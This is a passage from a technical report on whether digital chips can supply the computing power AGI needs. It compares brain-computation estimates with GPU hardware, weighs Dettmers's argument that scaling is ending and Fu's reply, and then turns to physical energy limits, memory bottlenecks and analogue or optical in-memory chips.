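In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computing power at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about a million times Carlsmith's central figure. They differ mainly over what a neuron does. In Carlsmith's simplest model, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Dettmers thinks a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, also do a great deal of processing, so one neuron resembles a small multi-layer network.

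Some evidence supports Dettmers's view. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cortex, and it needed seven layers. Running it takes about 10^10 FLOP/s, so 100 billion copies would need 10^21, almost exactly his figure. But the network imitated a simulation rather than a living cell, and it may be much larger than necessary. Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of another detailed neuron model with over 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying a single non-linear step. It also isn't clear that the brain's abilities depend on every detail of what a neuron does. So the lower estimates seem more plausible, though the evidence is too thin to rule out Dettmers's.

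### One accelerator and one cluster compared with a brain

Nvidia's B200 accelerator, announced in 2024, does up to 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Eight bits is probably precise enough, since most estimates of a synapse's precision are about five bits or lower. The table compares the B200 with a brain that needs 10^15 FLOP/s, assuming 10^14 synapses, one spike per second at each synapse, and 10 FLOP per spike. The last column is for 100,000 B200s, Perkowitz's figure for the number of GPUs in the largest training runs.

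| | Brain | One B200 | 100,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10^15 FLOP/s | 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Memory | 100 terabytes, at one byte per synapse | 0.192 terabytes | 19,200 terabytes |
| Bandwidth | 100 terabytes a second, at one byte per spike | 8 terabytes a second | 800,000 terabytes a second |
| Power | 20 watts | 1,000 watts | 100 megawatts, for the chips alone |

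**Speed.** If the brain needs about 10^15 FLOP/s, one B200 is more than four times as fast as necessary. If it needs 10^17 FLOP/s, matching it takes about 22 B200s. If Dettmers is right, even the cluster has less than half the speed of one brain.

Storing one byte for every synapse in a human brain would take the memory of about 520 chips. The cluster therefore has enough memory for only 192 brains, though it has enough speed for 450,000. However, many copies of a finished model can share one set of weights in memory.

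Fetching one byte for every spike would take the bandwidth of about 13 chips. Together they would draw about 13 kilowatts, more than 600 times as much power as a brain uses.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, so its energy efficiency depends on how much computation it does. At 10^15 FLOP/s it does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 11 times as many as the B200. At 10^17 FLOP/s the brain is about 1,100 times as efficient as the chip. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the chip is about nine times as efficient as the brain. This uncertainty makes the brain's low power use weaker evidence against silicon.

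On these figures, the brain's largest advantages over digital chips are in storing and moving its weights, not in arithmetic, so a new substrate that only did faster arithmetic would not help much. However, an AGI might not need one byte for every synapse.

### The argument that one gaming PC is enough

The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks AGI would need relatively little memory. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run an AGI at human speed. His standard for AGI is high: it must match the mathematician John von Neumann at inventing science and technology. But his estimate is for AGI a few years after people learn how to build it, when they have had time to make the software efficient.

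Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's method and chooses numbers near the bottom of each range, 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second and one FLOP per spike. He then argues that this estimate is still too high, because a program can carry out the brain's algorithm directly without imitating neurons. In an example added in December 2025, he describes a near-perfect emulator of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, that struggled to run at full speed on a PC with a clock 1,000 times faster. Less exact but good enough emulators had run on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s. He would therefore cut the brain estimate by perhaps a factor of 100, though he admits he doesn't justify that number. He settles on 10^14 FLOP/s as a conservative upper limit, slightly above the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s of an RTX 4090 graphics card.

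His argument about memory is more original. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as grammar and celebrity gossip, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, which is only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes suggests that the brain uses so many synapses because they calculate as well as store information, so one fact may need a thousand of them. The RTX 4090 can read a terabyte a second from its memory, enough to go through all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

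In June 2024 Byrnes withdrew the 10-gigabyte figure after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, which might take 3 gigabytes or more on their own. He now feels more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes, but he kept the 75%. The higher limit is a problem for his argument because the RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. At 100 gigabytes, the model would need five such cards or would have to keep most of its knowledge in the PC's main memory, which is much slower. Using main memory might still work if the AGI needs only a small part of its knowledge at any moment, as he thinks people do.

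Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and will make up for it with far more hardware. Jacob Cannell, whose criticism led Byrnes to lower his probabilities a little, thinks that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs, mainly for their memory, which would still be a small data centre by today's standards. The 75% still looks too high, because it depends on an algorithm that nobody has written and on several guesses that must all be roughly right.

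### The argument that AGI will cost too much

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, had a doctorate on possible successors to the silicon transistor. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They multiply the probabilities of ten steps towards it and get 0.4%. One step is that running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for each human it replaces. They give this a 16% chance by 2043, assuming that people have already invented the algorithms and a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans.

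Their reasoning about hardware has four parts:

1. The brain does 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which is close to Dettmers's estimate.
2. Computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain.
3. Chips will improve by no more than about 100-fold within 15 years, which leaves them about 1,000 times too expensive.
4. An AGI might need much more or much less computation than the brain. There is an 80% chance that the true figure is within a factor of 10,000 either way.

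On these assumptions, AGI becomes affordable only if it needs at most a thousandth of the brain's computation. If the uncertainty in the fourth step follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is about 17%, close to their 16%.

In this simplified version, their pessimism comes more from their estimate of the brain's computing power than from their view of the chip industry. Leaving chips at their 2023 efficiency lowers the probability from 17% to about 5%. Replacing only their brain estimate with Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s raises it to about 79%, and even 10^17 FLOP/s gives about 56%.

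Their estimate of 2023 costs holds up well. According to Byrnes, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost less than $10 an hour to rent in January 2023. At that price, $25 an hour paid for 20 chips, which together did about 6 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Their estimate for the brain is 16,000 to 160,000 times higher. But if the brain needs only 10^15 FLOP/s, renting enough of these chips to match its speed would have cost about $4 an hour, before allowing for memory.

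Prices since then mostly support their caution about hardware. The RTX 4090 launched in 2022 at $1,599, and its successor, the RTX 5090, launched in 2025 at $1,999. The new card is about 27% faster but costs 25% more, so speed per dollar barely changed. It also uses 28% more power. Data-centre chips have improved more, with 16-bit operations per joule rising nearly threefold in the roughly four and a half years between the A100 of 2020 and the B200. At that rate, 15 years would bring a gain of about 35-fold, well within their limit of 100, though chips may not keep improving that fast.

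The price of using AI has fallen much faster than the price of chips. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of GPT-4's output. In July 2024 it charged 60 cents for the same amount from GPT-4o mini, which scored 82% on a common test of general knowledge, compared with GPT-4's 86%. Prices don't always follow costs, but chips did not become 100 times cheaper in 16 months. Most of the saving probably came from smaller models and better software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for such gains only through the wide range in their fourth step.

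Even these pessimists do not expect a new substrate to solve the problem. They write that transformative AGI by 2043 would "almost certainly" run on semiconductor transistors. They think AGI will stay expensive partly because the transistor has no real successor.

### Why matching the brain may be neither necessary nor sufficient

A machine may not need the brain's computing power to do the brain's work. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2018 that programs far simpler than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. Byrnes roughly checked this and found that such a program needs fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. A chip can multiply two long numbers in one FLOP, while a person doing it mentally uses an enormous number of neural spikes. The brain had to be made of slow, unreliable cells, fit inside a skull and run on food. It also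 evolved under little pressure to be good at writing software or proving theorems.

Christiano expects that some tasks use most of the brain almost as efficiently as possible. If so, an AGI as defined here would need computing power near the brain's for those tasks, even if most jobs require much less.

Matching a brain takes more than computing power. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet as of Carlsmith's 2020 report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Any laptop could do the arithmetic for 302 simple neurons, but researchers did not know how strong each connection is or how each cell responds.

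### Why training takes more than running

All the estimates above are for running a finished system. Training takes far more computation because it requires running the system a huge number of times. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more.

At 10^15 FLOP/s, a human brain would perform about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in its first twenty years. A cluster of 100,000 B200s could do that in 23 minutes at full speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, more than 30 times as much. GPT-4 was not an AGI, so either the brain does far more than 10^15 FLOP/s or it learns much more from the same amount of computation. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, because a child hears and reads a tiny fraction of the words in GPT-4's training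 data.

Byrnes compares the computation used in training with the computation used in one year of work afterwards. For a 20-year-old engineer, the ratio is about 20. The writer Holden Karnofsky has suggested that for AI it might be several hundred million. For a system that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, a ratio of 300 million would mean a training run of about 10^31 FLOP, which would take the same cluster nearly 700 years.

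Some people explain the difference by saying that the brain has far more capacity than a lifetime can fill, and that evolution could not have produced people who take millions of years to finish learning. Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it is the main reason. He leans towards the simpler view that the brain and today's models use different algorithms. The 20 years in the comparison also leave out the evolution that shaped the brain's wiring before birth. If AGI needs something close to Karnofsky's ratio, the case for more efficient hardware is much stronger for training than for running the finished system. A better learning algorithm could remove most of the need for that hardware without changing the chips.

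## Will digital chips stop improving before AGI is built?

Nobody has found a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's. Until someone does, progress towards AGI will probably depend on ever larger training runs, which need either better chips or bigger budgets. Dettmers (2025) argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that chips have little room left to improve. This argument doesn't depend on his very high estimate of the brain's computing power, which would by itself put AGI far beyond present hardware.

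### Dettmers's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Moving data costs more than arithmetic. A processor has to bring numbers together before it can combine them, and smaller transistors help much more with the combining than with the moving. Dettmers points to caches, the fast memories on a processor chip. They all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they lie farther from the core. He thinks a chip rated at 10^19 FLOP/s would be easy to build and useless, because no memory could keep it supplied.
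2. GPUs have used up their easy gains. In his view, performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then designers have added features that work only once, such as 16-bit arithmetic, circuits specialised for matrix multiplication (called tensor cores), HBM, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.
3. Steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. For years GPUs improved exponentially too, which cancelled out the growing cost. Now AI developers have to pay for all of it.
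4. Developers therefore have one or perhaps two years of scaling left. Better connections between the chips in a rack will still help, but those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

The first step overstates how fast the time and energy needed to move data grow with distance. Dettmers says they grow with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay along a plain wire, because the wire's resistance and its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) both grow with its length. But the energy grows only in proportion to the length, and chip designers put amplifiers along long wires so that the delay does too. Moving data still takes a lot of time and energy.

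Dettmers also defines AGI more broadly than this report does, to include physical work. About half of his case against AGI is that collecting data for robots costs too much and that most of the remaining jobs robots could do aren't worth automating. Those points don't apply to an AI that only does intellectual work.

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers never considers another substrate. The only chip improvements he still expects are better high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chiplets (several small chips joined in one package) and advanced packaging. His example of a shift to other hardware is Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which are also digital. In *Comments on: Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), a reader named Dirk Bruere objected that the essay ignores analogue approaches such as memristors, components whose resistance can store a number. On The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (January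 2026), Dettmers blamed memory movement and the von Neumann bottleneck, the narrow channel between processor and memory. These are problems of architecture, and a digital chip that did its arithmetic inside the memory would partly solve them.

He doesn't think silicon is unusually limited either. He argues that human brains have also reached their maximum size, because a pregnant woman could not absorb enough food to support a bigger one. By that reasoning, we should expect other materials to reach limits too.

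### Fu's reply

A week later Dan Fu, who leads a team that writes low-level GPU programs at the cloud company Together AI, published an answer called "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his three main points about hardware. Training runs for models such as DeepSeek-V3 do only about 20% of the arithmetic that their chips could do at full speed, and finished models often use less than 10%. Developers had yet to benefit much from training with 4-bit numbers. The models in use had been trained on older chips, so they were weak evidence of what the newest clusters could do.

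When chips run at 20% utilization, software can't recover all of the missing 80%, because chips stand idle largely when memory and networks can't supply data fast enough, as Dettmers himself complains. Software can recover a lot when the programs are new. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes an AMD chip whose output on one DeepSeek model rose 110-fold in 26 days, from about 20 tokens a second, through software changes alone. But a mature training program is much more efficient to begin with. Developers who raised utilization from 20% to 60%, close to the best reported for large runs, would triple their useful computation.

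Some training can now use 4-bit numbers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* that Nvidia's latest 4-bit format supports training at close to 16-bit accuracy, but they work with Nvidia, so this is a vendor's claim. According to the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek has released a large model whose weights mix 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. Going from 8 bits to 4 doubles a chip's rated speed, but there is little room to go lower, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four.

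Multiplying the two gains gives a factor of six. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a factor of six equals about 13 months of growth. Each gain can be made only once, so these two points of Fu's postpone the outcome Dettmers predicts by about a year but don't change it.

Fu's point about lag is stronger. Nvidia began selling its Grace Blackwell systems in late 2024, and an article in The Next Web (2026) links them to the training of GPT-6 Astra, which came out nearly two years later. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Running for three months at 20% of its rated speed, the poor utilisation that Fu complains about, it could train a model with about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is nearly five times the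 roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used for Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI lists.

### How far chips are from the limits of physics

Neither of them calculates how much better a digital chip could get. The Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release, sets a floor:

E = k T ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, print 4 × 10^-21 because they leave out the factor ln 2, but the slip is too small to affect their results. The table compares the limit with their figures for real chips.

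| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, theoretical minimum | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| Reliable switch that turns its energy into heat, estimated minimum | 3 × 10^-20 to 6 × 10^-19 | 10 to 200 |
| Switching one CMOS gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit FLOP, arithmetic only | 1.5 × 10^-13 | 52 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^-13 | 210 million |
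| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10^-12 | 1.7 billion |

A FLOP switches hundreds or thousands of gates, so its multiple would be large even on a perfect chip. The last two rows matter more. Reading one 16-bit number from main memory takes about 8 × 10^-11 joules, as much as 530 arithmetic operations. To save energy, programs fetch a weight once and use it on many inputs.

Ordinary digital logic cannot close most of the gap between present chips and the Landauer limit. A switch that used only the minimum energy would flip at random from heat, so reliable switching takes 10 to 100 times as much. Voltage is another constraint, because the energy needed to charge a wire or a gate grows with the square of the voltage. Chips run at about 0.7 volts. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but a transistor at that voltage passes only about four times as much current on as off, and complex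 circuits would make constant errors. One analysis that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at about 0.5 volts, which would halve the energy. Others find that small circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, which would cut it twelvefold.

To estimate the overall headroom, Ho and colleagues add up the energy of switching transistors and the energy of charging the wires between them:

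E = Q N + C L N V²

They give each quantity a range for the best chip that engineers might ever build:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| N, switches per 4-bit operation, each charging one wire | 30 to 3,000 |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| L, average length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
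| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 5 × 10^-17 joules for the transistors and about the same for the wires. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random many times and got an average of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4 bits. The size of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so they divide by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at 16 bits. The H100, Nvidia's leading chip when they wrote, does 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so anything from 40-fold to 1,000-fold would be unsurprising.

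The ranges are judgements, and the range for N alone spans a factor of 100. N depends on how much of a chip's circuitry does things other than arithmetic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle, while a bare multiplier needs about 4,800. Part of the headroom could therefore come from better chip design, without changing the transistor.

If chips keep improving at the rate reported in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024), then counting from the H100's launch in 2022, they would reach the 207-fold limit around 2038, or a 40-fold limit around 2033. On this evidence, energy limits won't stop digital chips from improving within the one or two years Dettmers gives, but they could within the next ten.

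The calculation also covers only a narrow kind of chip. Ho and colleagues exclude analogue and optical machines, carbon nanotubes, in-memory computing, and reversible logic, which recovers a circuit's stored energy instead of letting it turn to heat. Engineers could build reversible logic and digital in-memory computing from ordinary CMOS transistors, so digital machines may have more than a 207-fold improvement left without a new substrate.

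Smaller transistors will contribute little. The gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, is about 48 nanometres in chips sold as "3 nanometre", and the industry's 2022 roadmap projects that it will shrink only to 38 by 2037. Even if transistors shrank by the same proportion in the other direction, only 1.6 times as many would fit in the same area. In a 2023 article for the magazine Asterisk, Sarah Constantin gives two reasons for the slowdown. Heat would randomly switch gates shorter than 4 or 5 nanometres, and the light that factories use to print circuits can't draw much finer lines. She expected chips to reach both limits by about 2030. Stacking transistors, as IBM has done in its research chip, gets around part of this problem.

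Constantin also reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. AI chips have still become far cheaper per operation since then because designers devote more of the transistors to matrix arithmetic and use numbers with fewer bits.

### The memory wall and a forecast that failed

Memory is a more immediate problem than heat. In the 20 years before Constantin's article, peak processor speed rose about 90,000-fold (77% a year), while the bandwidth of DRAM, the usual type of main memory, rose about 30-fold (19% a year). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is faster but expensive. Constantin gives a price of $120 per gigabyte for the most advanced kind, compared with about $3 for ordinary memory. Stacking more layers of HBM also makes it harder to remove heat.

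In the most pessimistic of the futures she described, memory limits everything. The best training runs on Nvidia's A100 chips kept them busy about 60% of the time, so a six-month run spent about two and a half months waiting for data to move to and from memory. If developers refused to let that waiting time more than double, and bandwidth kept growing slowly, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, or roughly 19% a year from 2023. She wrote that this "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040".

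OpenAI released a model named GPT-5 in August 2025. The name is weak evidence of how much computation the model used, but estimates of training compute also contradict the forecast. Developers passed Constantin's limit for 2040 in about two years. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 25 times as much computation to train as GPT-4, the leading model when she wrote.

The scenario failed because it modeled memory as one channel shared by a whole training run. Each accelerator has its own memory, so 100,000 chips have 100,000 times the bandwidth of one. The chips can access their memory at the same time, so buying more of them helps, although Constantin argued that it wouldn't because every extra piece of training data requires more memory accesses. HBM also improved much faster than ordinary memory. From the A100 of 2020 to the B200, its bandwidth rose about fivefold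 while 16-bit speed rose about sevenfold, so bandwidth fell behind by less than a third. Constantin also wrote that looser memory limits would allow 100-fold to 1,000-fold growth by 2030, which now looks like the better forecast.

Using more chips replaces the memory problem with a communication problem. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide the work. Chips can process different examples, hold different slices of each weight matrix, handle different layers of the network, or hold different "experts", sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. All four require the chips to exchange data. When chips process different examples, each copy of the model needs the results from all the others. With a trillion weights, each copy receives about two trillion numbers after every batch of examples, however many copies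 there are.

Larger batches make the messages less frequent, but beyond a certain size the extra examples are mostly redundant, so training still needs a minimum number of steps. These steps have to run one after another, and so do the layers within each step. If a run needs a million steps and each step passes through 100 layers forwards and then backwards, finishing in three months leaves about 40 milliseconds for each pass through a layer. Training a bigger model means fitting more arithmetic, on more chips, into those 40 milliseconds, and eventually the delay of the signals between chips uses up the time.

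Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that in a three-month training run on typical 2024 hardware, chips begin to spend much more time idle above about 10^28 FLOP. Faster specialised connections would raise that threshold to about 10^30, but communication delay would make runs above about 10^31 impossible. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, they would reach 10^28 FLOP in 2027 and 10^31 in late 2031.

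The year 2027 is close to Dettmers's deadline, but developers can pay for the efficiency they lose at that point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better connections could extend the limits by at most a factor of about 100. To go further, they look to algorithms that can use bigger batches, or to networks with fewer, wider layers. Their model is theoretical, since testing it would take millions of GPUs. It also leaves out some of the work of real training, so the real limits may be lower.

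Memory still limits the use of trained models. AI agents in long conversations have to keep a record of the earlier text. SemiAnalysis reports that these records overflow the HBM, so operators move them to ordinary memory or disks, which are much slower.

### The record since the essay

Dettmers predicted that scaling would last until about the end of 2026 or 2027, so nobody can fully judge that prediction yet. His statements about chips are easier to check.

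Epoch AI calculated how much computing performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Its measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a chip doesn't score higher simply by using shorter numbers. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The GB300, the latest of these, delivers about 37 times as much per dollar as the P100 of 2016, but the P100 had no tensor cores, so that figure includes one of Dettmers's one-time gains. The GB300 also delivers more than 3.5 times as much per dollar as the A100 of 2020, which had both tensor cores and HBM. That increase is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018.

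These are peak speeds from specification sheets, and Dettmers argues that memory can't keep up with them. But measurements of useful work don't support him either. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its AI chips' capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Software and better system design probably account for most of the difference, as Fu predicted.

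Dettmers has a stronger argument about the transistor itself. Blackwell chips join two large pieces of silicon in one package, and packaging was one of the few gains he still expected. They have 208 billion transistors against the H100's 80 billion and do about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations a second, so speed grew slightly less than the number of transistors. The B200 also does only about 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100, a gain of about 22% a year, well below the 40% that Rahman found. Gaming cards have stalled too, as the small improvement from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 showed.

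He is also right about money. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, so spending accounts for more than three quarters of the fivefold annual growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $500 million in 2025 to about $900 billion in 2031, so budgets will probably end the growth in compute before signal delays do.

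Capabilities have not levelled off. Dettmers suggested that Google's new Gemini model, Gemini 3 Pro, might mark a plateau. It scored 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combination of many benchmarks, and ten months later GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The faster rate owed a lot to a new training method. The index's scale is partly arbitrary, but a roughly constant gain each year from fivefold more computation fits the pattern Dettmers describes in his third step, and the resources have not run out yet.

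Electricity and building permits may run short first. Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and that companies can build one of that size in about two years. SemiAnalysis headlines from November 2026 describe the construction planned for 2027 as largely secure and that planned for 2028 as less certain, mainly because of a freeze on permits in Texas. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from sixfold in 2023. That is half the growth rate of the largest training runs, so leading companies need a larger share of the world's chips every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025. A company whose share started at 12.5% and doubled every year would need every AI chip in the world by the end of 2028.

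Training times can't keep growing either. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 once runs stop getting longer. So Dettmers may be roughly right about when scaling slows, though more because of money, permits and developers' unwillingness to wait for longer runs than because GPUs reach a physical limit.

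### When a wall would support a new substrate

A limit on how far digital chips can improve supports the case for a new substrate only if AGI needs more computing power than digital chips can reach and the new substrate doesn't face the same limit.

Nobody knows how far away AGI is, but Ho and colleagues' limit on the energy efficiency of digital chips can be compared with estimates of the brain's computation. At that limit, 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, a machine that did 10^21 FLOP/s, about Dettmers's estimate for the brain, would need 3.4 megawatts for the arithmetic. Many data centres already draw more. With Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, the same technology would need 3.4 watts, less than the brain uses. On most estimates, then, the energy limit of digital chips leaves a lot of room for running a finished AGI. Training is harder to judge, because nobody knows how much of it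 an AGI would need.

The second condition is different for each of the limits:

| Limit on digital chips | Would a different device or signal avoid it? |
|---|---|
| Energy of switching and wires | Possibly, if it used less energy for the same calculation |
| Moving weights from memory | Only if it also stored the weights where it did the arithmetic |
| Delays between chips, steps and layers | No, if it used the same algorithm, because no signal travels faster than light |
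| Cost and power of huge training runs | Partly, if it were much cheaper or more efficient |
| Diminishing returns from computation | No |

The last row is the core of Dettmers's argument, and it does not depend on silicon. Constantin describes the relationship OpenAI found in 2020, in which ten times as much computation reduces a language model's prediction error by about 11%. The same relationship would hold on a machine that computed with light.

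A new substrate would be another one-time gain in Dettmers's sense, though perhaps a bigger one than tensor cores or 4-bit numbers. If it made training 100 times cheaper, using all of that gain for a bigger run would reduce the prediction error by about 21% under OpenAI's rule. At the present growth rate of fivefold a year, the gain would equal less than three years of scaling.

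## Could analogue or optical chips run neural networks better than digital ones?

Analogue in-memory chips do arithmetic where the weights are stored, which saves the time and energy of moving them, and optical chips may do arithmetic faster. Both run today's neural networks and change only how the machine multiplies matrices. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that analogue machines can compute everything digital machines can and nothing more, once the theory allows for noise, so the case for these chips rests on speed and energy use.

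### Multiplying with resistors

A resistive crossbar is a grid of wires with a small adjustable resistor at every crossing. Each resistor stores one weight as its conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. To do a multiplication, the chip puts a voltage on each input wire in proportion to the input number. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor equals its conductance times the voltage. By Kirchhoff's current law, all the currents that flow into one output wire add up. The total on output wire i is

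I_i = Σ_j G_ij V_j

where G_ij is the conductance that joins input wire j to output wire i. This is the sum that a layer of a neural network needs before it applies its non-linear function.

Suppose the weights are 3 and 1 for the first output and 2 and 4 for the second, and the inputs are 2 and 1. Let 10 microsiemens stand for a weight of 1 and 0.1 volts for an input of 1, so that one microamp of output stands for 1. The two currents are:

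- 30 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 7 microamps
- 20 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 8 microamps

Now suppose every conductance is off by 5%, the first too high and the other three too low. They become 31.5, 9.5, 19 and 38, and the currents become 7.25 and 7.6 microamps, which are off by 3.6% and 5%. If the currents are the network's scores for two possible answers, the gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.35 microamps, so a little more noise could reverse the result.

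In real networks, a bigger crossbar does little to reduce the relative error of its sums. Independent errors partly cancel, but so do the products, because the weights are a mix of positive and negative. With a typical error of 5% in each of 256 products, the error in the sum stays near 5% of a typical output. If the products were all positive and about equal, the error would be only about 0.3% of the sum.

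A common choice of resistor is a speck of phase-change material, which conducts well when its atoms form a crystal and badly when they are disordered. Pulses of current can set its conductance anywhere in between. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh et al., 2022) describes an IBM research chip with 64 crossbars, each holding 256 × 256 weights. Each weight uses four phase-change cells, two for positive values and two for negative ones. One crossbar does 65,536 multiplications at once without fetching any weights.

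### What takes back the gain

The rest of the machine is digital, so an analogue chip has to convert each input into an electrical signal and each output current back into a number. A 256 × 256 crossbar needs only 256 output conversions for its 65,536 multiplications, and a larger one would need fewer conversions per multiplication. But a larger crossbar also has longer wires, which lose more voltage. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2024) limits its arrays to 64 × 64 for this reason.

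Larger sums also need more precise converters. If weights and inputs are 4-bit numbers from 0 to 15, one product can be as large as 225, and a sum of 256 products can be as large as 57,600. An 8-bit converter has 256 levels, so each level covers a range of 225. The converter could therefore miss an entire product of the largest possible size.

Moradifirouzabadi, Dodla and Kang (2024), in *An Analog and Digital Hybrid Attention Accelerator for Transformers*, measured how much the surrounding electronics reduce a real chip's energy efficiency. The chip's analogue part quickly estimates which earlier words in a text matter least and discards 75% of them. A digital part then does the exact arithmetic on the rest. The analogue part performed 14.8 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), while the whole chip achieved 1.65 TOPS/W, about a ninth as much.

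**Precision.** Averaging repeated readings reduces random noise only in proportion to the square root of their number, so halving the noise, which adds one bit of precision, takes four times as many readings. In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) measured this on an optical processor. A single reading had an output error of 19%, and the average of four had 11%. More averaging reduced the error to about 3% but no lower, mostly because the weights were slightly wrong.

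**Drift.** The conductance of a phase-change cell falls after the chip writes it:

G(t) = G(t₀) (t/t₀)^(−ν)

If ν is 0.05, a cell loses 30% of its conductance between one minute and one day after writing. The chip can correct the average loss by multiplying all its results by one factor. But ν varies between cells, so after the correction a cell with a ν of 0.04 is about 7% too high and one with a ν of 0.06 is about 7% too low. Le Gallo and colleagues rate IBM's chip, with its errors included, as about as precise as a digital one with weights of three to four bits.

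Engineers are still working on the memory cell. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) describes a cell that uses less phase-change material, so writing takes less energy, and has a conducting layer alongside that material to make reading steadier.

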